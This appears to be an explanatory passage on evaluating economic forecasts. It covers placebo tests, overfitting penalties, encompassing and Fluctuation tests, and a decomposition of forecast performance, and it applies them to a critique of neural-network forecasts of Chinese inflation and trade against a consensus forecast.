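Shuffling must preserve the persistence of economic data. Year-on-year inflation moves slowly, and shuffling individual months destroys that pattern, which makes the placebo too easy to tell from the real data. One solution is to leave inflation and its lags in place and shift the surveys by several years, so that each month of inflation is paired with surveys from the wrong period. The surveys keep their own persistence but lose their connection to inflation. If the network still fits the training months as closely as before, the original fit did not depend on that connection.

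The placebo test should also redo every choice the forecaster made, including the number of hidden units. A forecaster who tried ten designs on the real data but only one on the shuffled data would underestimate how much of the fit came from the search. Hansen and Timmermann ran a placebo test of this kind when they searched through regressions on pure noise and found that the best of many models usually beat the true one in sample.

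Adding random inputs tests whether the penalty is strong enough. Ten random series raise the forecast error of the unpenalised model with 80 strong inputs from 1.04 to 2.20, while its in-sample error falls from 0.04 to 0.02. With the best penalty, the forecast error rises only from 0.45 to 0.48. If random inputs make a model's forecasts much worse, better surveys alone will not solve the problem.

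### More months and more inputs

When the sample grows from 100 to 400 months, the error of the 80-parameter model with strong inputs falls from 1.04 to 0.25, but the model that lacks half the signal barely improves. Adding more data from before a shift doesn't help either.

Macroeconomists can rarely quadruple a sample, but they can pool countries, as Fen and Undavia did, or test shorter samples. A network can be trained on the last 60, 80 and 100 months before the same test period. If the forecast error falls as the sample grows, more data would probably reduce it further. If the error levels off, the limit lies in the inputs or the form of the model. If the error rises, the economy probably worked differently in the older months.

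Testing whether better inputs would help is harder, because new inputs usually bring new weights. Suppose a forecaster replaces the small model that lacks half the signal with the 80-parameter model that has all of it. The new inputs reduce the noise variance from 0.6 to 0.2, but the forecast error rises from 0.63 to 1.04 because estimating 80 weights adds more than twice as much error as the inputs remove. The rise therefore doesn't show that the inputs are useless. If the complete signal came in five inputs instead of 80, the error would fall to 0.21.

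For a fair comparison after adding new series, the forecaster strengthens the penalty until the larger network has the same effective number of weights as the smaller one. Any improvement must then come mainly from better information. The forecaster can also run the test in reverse, removing one group of inputs at a time and loosening the penalty to keep that number constant.

Removing groups of predictors one at a time can mislead when the groups overlap, because two similar surveys can each look unnecessary while the other remains in the model. *Anatomy of out of sample forecasting accuracy* (2022) handles this with a measure based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The measure gives each predictor a share of the out-of-sample loss, and the shares add up to the total. The paper applies it to machine learning forecasts of US inflation.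 A survey that strongly affects the fitted values but increases the out-of-sample loss is a likely source of overfitting.

### Does the consensus add anything?

The consensus forecast can show whether usable information existed that the network missed. The forecaster regresses the network's errors on the gap between the two forecasts:

outcome − network forecast = λ × (consensus − network forecast) + error

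The best combination of the network's forecast and the consensus gives the consensus a weight of λ. If λ is zero, the consensus adds nothing, and statisticians say that the network's forecast encompasses it. If λ is 1, the combination gives the network no weight. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, express encompassing as a test of whether the average of u₀² − u₀u₁ is zero, where u₀ is the error of the forecast under test, here the network's, and u₁ is the error of its rival, the consensus. The expression equals u₀ × (u₀ − u₁), which is the network's error times the gap between the forecasts. The test therefore checks whether the network's forecast tends to be too low when the consensus is higher and too high when the consensus is lower.

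Suppose the network's errors have a variance of 1, the consensus's errors have a variance of 0.5, and the covariance between them is 0.3. Then

λ = (1 − 0.3) / (1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3) = 0.78

The best combination gives the consensus a weight of 0.78 and the network 0.22, with an error variance of 0.46. A network that is less accurate than the consensus can therefore still improve on it slightly. This requires the correlation between the two sets of errors to be lower than the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. If the network's typical error is three times the consensus's, the correlation has to be below a third. Tang recommends that networks assist or even replace human judgment, and a network too inaccurate to replace forecasters may still be able to assist them.

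A positive λ does not by itself prove that the network's inputs lacked information. An overfitted forecast swings too widely, so combining it with almost any sensible forecast improves it, even the historical mean. In the case with strong inputs and 80 parameters, multiplying every forecast by 0.49 (with the target measured from its mean) reduces the error from 1.04 to 0.61 without any new information. The forecaster should therefore first correct the scale of the network's forecast by regressing the outcomes on it, then check whether adding the consensus improves the result.

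In *Statistical Inference for Score Decomposition*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) developed formal tests that separate a forecast's calibration (errors that rescaling would remove) from its discrimination (how much information it contains). For survey forecasts of inflation, they found that discrimination can differ significantly between forecasts even when overall accuracy does not.

Institutions may submit their forecasts after the month has ended, so a consensus from before the month began gives a fairer test. If it still adds information, the forecaster can run the same test on the shrunk linear regression. If the consensus improves the network's forecasts but not the regression's, the information was already in the inputs and the network failed to extract it.

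### Dating the failure

An average error over the whole test period can hide when a model stopped working. Suppose the test period has 100 months and the mean of the target shifts by 1 after the first 50. The small model with strong inputs has an error of 0.21 before the shift and 1.21 after it, averaging 0.71. A forecaster who saw only the average might blame slightly weak inputs. Plotting the average error over a moving window of, say, 24 months would show a sharp rise in the middle, whereas an overfitted model's error would be about equally large throughout.

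If the shift happens at the start of the test period, the errors look equally large in every window and the plot can't date the shift. The sign of the errors then helps distinguish a shift from overfitting. After the shift, the model's forecasts are too low by 1 on average, and that bias accounts for 1.00 of its 1.21 mean squared error. An overfitted regression's forecasts are too high about as often as they are too low.

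Biases can also cancel over time. Rossi tested two-quarter-ahead US inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff and by the Survey of Professional Forecasters. A conventional test detected no bias in either, with p-values of about 0.8, because both sets of forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for about two decades after 1980. A version of the test that repeats the calculation in rolling windows detected bias in both.

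Rossi recommends comparing two models with the Fluctuation test, which she developed with Giacomini. It calculates the difference between the models' squared errors in each rolling window, divides it by an estimate of its chance variation, and takes the largest value. Because the largest of many values is more likely to be high by chance, the critical value is higher than for an ordinary test. A related test checks for a single large reversal and estimates its date. In *Dissecting Models' Forecasting Performance*, Siliverstovs keeps a running total of the differences in squared errors, which rises while one model forecasts better and falls while the other does, then uses a statistical method to date its changes of direction.

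Rossi compared two models of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. One was a random walk, which predicts no change, and the other was interest parity, which predicts the change from the difference between the two countries' interest rates. On monthly data from 1973, the random walk had a mean squared error of 0.0245 and interest parity 0.0249, and the difference was not significant in standard tests. A rolling comparison showed that interest parity was the better model in the mid-1980s but lost its advantage afterwards. Its poor average record therefore does not mean that interest rates never contained any information about the exchange rate.

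### Splitting one forecasting record into three parts

Rossi and Sekhposyan (2011), in *Understanding models' forecasting performance*, combine several of these questions in a single calculation. They divide a model's forecasting performance into components that measure instability, predictive content and overfitting. The components are uncorrelated in large samples, so a forecaster can examine each one separately. The calculation works as follows:

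1. At each forecast date, estimate the model and the benchmark on a rolling window. Record the model's in-sample gain, which is the benchmark's squared error minus the model's in the last month of the window.
2. Record the out-of-sample gain for the forecast made on that date.
3. Regress the out-of-sample gains on the in-sample gains, without a constant.
4. The slope times the average in-sample gain is the predictive content, the part of the good fit that carries over to forecasts.
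5. The average of what the regression leaves unexplained measures overfitting.
6. The departures of the rolling average gain from its overall average measure instability.

Suppose the model's in-sample gain averages 0.50, its out-of-sample gain averages −0.20 and the slope is 0.10. The predictive content is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, and the overfitting component is the remainder, −0.20 − 0.05 = −0.25. If the rolling average of the out-of-sample gain stays close to −0.20, the model fitted noise. If it falls from 0.30 in the early years to −0.70 in the later ones, the model worked at first and later failed.

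Rossi and Sekhposyan applied the method to economic models of exchange rates, which have long forecast poorly, to find out why. The pound illustrates the problem, since its forecasting record changed over time in a way the average doesn't show.

The method's overfitting component contains every loss that the in-sample fit did not predict. If the economy changed just before the first forecast and the estimation window adapted slowly, the loss would be similar in many test months, and the method would count much of it as overfitting even though a break caused it. Giacomini and Rossi's test for a forecast breakdown has a similar ambiguity. Varying the penalty helps to resolve both ambiguities because it changes the model without changing the period.

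### What a short test can detect

Most of these tests rely on out-of-sample errors, and Inoue and Kilian warn that such tests often fail to detect a real relation. Splitting the sample leaves fewer observations for both estimating and testing the model.

Suppose an input explains 5 per cent of the target's variance and the forecaster has 100 independent months. A standard one-sided t-test on the full sample, at the 5 per cent level, has about a 74 per cent chance of detecting the relation. A test on the last 50 months that compares squared errors with those from forecasting the mean has only about a 20 per cent chance, even if the forecaster already knows the true coefficient. A forecaster who relied on the second test would usually dismiss a useful input.

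Inoue and Kilian found the same pattern in simulations with one slow-moving predictor. Across five ways of splitting the sample and ten strengths of the relation, in-sample tests were always more likely than out-of-sample tests to detect the relation. They also argue that in-sample tests are not naturally biased towards finding relations that don't exist. Useless inputs improve the fit, but an ordinary F-test accounts for the number of inputs.

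Searching through many models and reporting the best one causes false findings, but Inoue and Kilian argue that this affects out-of-sample tests as well as in-sample ones, because a researcher who has seen the out-of-sample results can try another predictor before publishing. They derive critical values that correct for the search, but these work only for linear models. A researcher could build infinitely many nonlinear models from the same predictors, so there is no complete list to correct for. For a network, a practical substitute is to repeat the whole search on many data sets with the target shuffled, which shows how good the best fit would be by luck.

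Hansen and Timmermann accept that out-of-sample tests are weak at showing whether a coefficient is zero, but defend them as a way to find out whether a model forecasts accurately with the data available at the time. Inoue and Kilian themselves note that these are different questions, and that a misspecified model may forecast better than the true one. This can happen when an input has a real effect so small that estimating it adds more error to the forecast than including it removes. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results, and add that good forecasts from a model that fits poorly are probably due to luck.

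The case for out-of-sample tests is stronger when there are many inputs. *Market Efficiency in the Age of Big Data* (Martin and Nagel, 2020) describes investors who have to learn how a large number of company characteristics affect future profits. Even though the investors use their data as well as anyone could, a researcher who later examines the whole record finds that the characteristics "predicted" returns, because the researcher has data that the investors lacked. The characteristics do not predict returns when forecasts use only the data available at the time.

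Their simplest example has as many characteristics as companies. Least squares then fits last year's profit growth exactly, including the noise, and forecasts the same growth for this year. The forecast error combines the independent noise from both years, so its variance is twice the noise variance. A forecast of zero growth has an error variance equal to the signal variance plus the noise variance, so it is more accurate whenever the signal variance is smaller than the noise variance.

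The same reasoning applies to the consensus inflation forecast. A researcher with dozens of surveys can probably find a combination that fits the consensus's past errors. That would not show that the institutions ignored usable information, because they could not have known the right combination in advance.

If a model beats its rivals on later data, that is fairly strong evidence that its inputs contain information, but failing to beat them over a few dozen months is only weak evidence that the inputs contain none.

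### What the Chinese results support

Tang assigned months to the training and test sets at random, so the consensus forecast should be about equally accurate in both, apart from chance. This makes it possible to compare the network's accuracy with that of the consensus in each set. Weak inputs, the wrong functional form and a changed economy should all affect the network's relative accuracy about equally in both sets. Overfitting makes the network look better in the training months and worse in the test months.

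The consumer price network's errors were close to zero in training but mostly much larger than the consensus's in the test. Only overfitting explains a change of that size, unless the few test months were very unusual. It is unknown how much information the network's inputs contained, so it could resemble either the 80-parameter model with strong inputs or the one with weak inputs in the first table. A stronger penalty would make the first model's forecasts useful, but would only make the second's as accurate as a constant.

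The producer price network may have forecast well despite an equally close fit because its inputs left little noise. In the linear formulas, a noise variance of 0.02 with 80 parameters gives a forecast error of only 0.10. But Tang did not compare the network with a forecast that repeats the last value, and the test months lay between training months, so a slow-moving target and an easy test could also explain the result.

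Relative to the consensus, the exports network performed about as well in the test months as in training. This suggests little overfitting, so the penalty probably held most of the network's 845 weights close to zero.

Tang attributes the imports network's worse results in the test months to its five limited inputs, but weak inputs should also have worsened its results in the training months, when it matched the consensus. Modest overfitting could explain the difference. With 52 training months, a regression with ten weights has a forecast error about 54 per cent above its in-sample error, so a network that matched the consensus in training would do clearly worse than it in the test. Better inputs might still have helped, because they would have left less noise to fit.

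The test samples are too small to support much more, with only about nine test months for consumer prices. With nine independent, normally distributed errors, a measured mean squared error of 1 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 3.3. That range covers most of the forecast errors in the first table, including those from overfitting, omitted inputs and a shift in the mean. The uncertainty is even greater in practice because errors in year-on-year rates are correlated from month to month.

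Counting the months in which each forecast came closer is no more informative. A forecast would have to be closer in at least eight of nine months to be judged better at the 5 per cent level. Even a forecast with a 70 per cent chance of being closer each month would manage this only about one time in five. For exports and imports, with about 15 test months each, the threshold is 12 months.

The strongest Chinese result is for fixed investment, where the network's error was much larger than the consensus forecast's in every one of about 17 test months. If the two were equally accurate and the months independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 131,000. Even if the months held only as much evidence as eight independent ones, it would be 1 in 256. The network clearly forecast worse than the consensus, but the size of its errors doesn't show why.

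### Which reruns would decide

Two checks on the consumer price network need no test months. Retraining the network would show its effective number of weights. Shifting the survey data by several years and retraining would show how much the near-perfect fit depended on the surveys. If the training error stayed close to zero, the original fit would be no evidence that the surveys predict inflation.

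Swapping the inputs would show whether the networks' forecasts differ because of the target or because of the information in the inputs. The consumer and producer price data cover the same 58 months, and nine of the 15 series in the consumer price network also appear among the 38 in the producer price network. The other 29 producer price series mostly measure firms' costs and the prices of raw materials. The test would need only four networks, one for each combination of target and input set, with the penalty adjusted to give all four the same effective complexity. If the 38 series also forecast consumer prices well, Tang's explanation is right. If the 15 series forecast producer prices well, producer prices are the easier target.

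The most informative rerun would use the data published since the study. Tang's sample ends in February 2020, and the official figures from March 2020 to October 2026 would add 80 months to the nine he tested on, if the surveys still exist. A forecast that is truly the more accurate one in 70 per cent of months would pass a 5 per cent test about 98 per cent of the time on 80 independent months, compared with one time in five on nine. Re-estimating each network every month using only past data would also avoid the leakage from a random split.

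The period includes the pandemic, so the forecaster would need to run two versions of each model, one with its weights fixed in February 2020 and one re-estimated every month. If the two versions' errors diverge sharply from a particular date, that would point to a change in the economy. If both versions lose to the consensus throughout, but a heavier penalty on the same 15 surveys removes most of their disadvantage, the original problem was overfitting. If no penalty removes it but using the 38 series does, the 15 surveys were too limited. If neither helps, the institutions were using information that none of these surveys contain, such as the price of vegetables.
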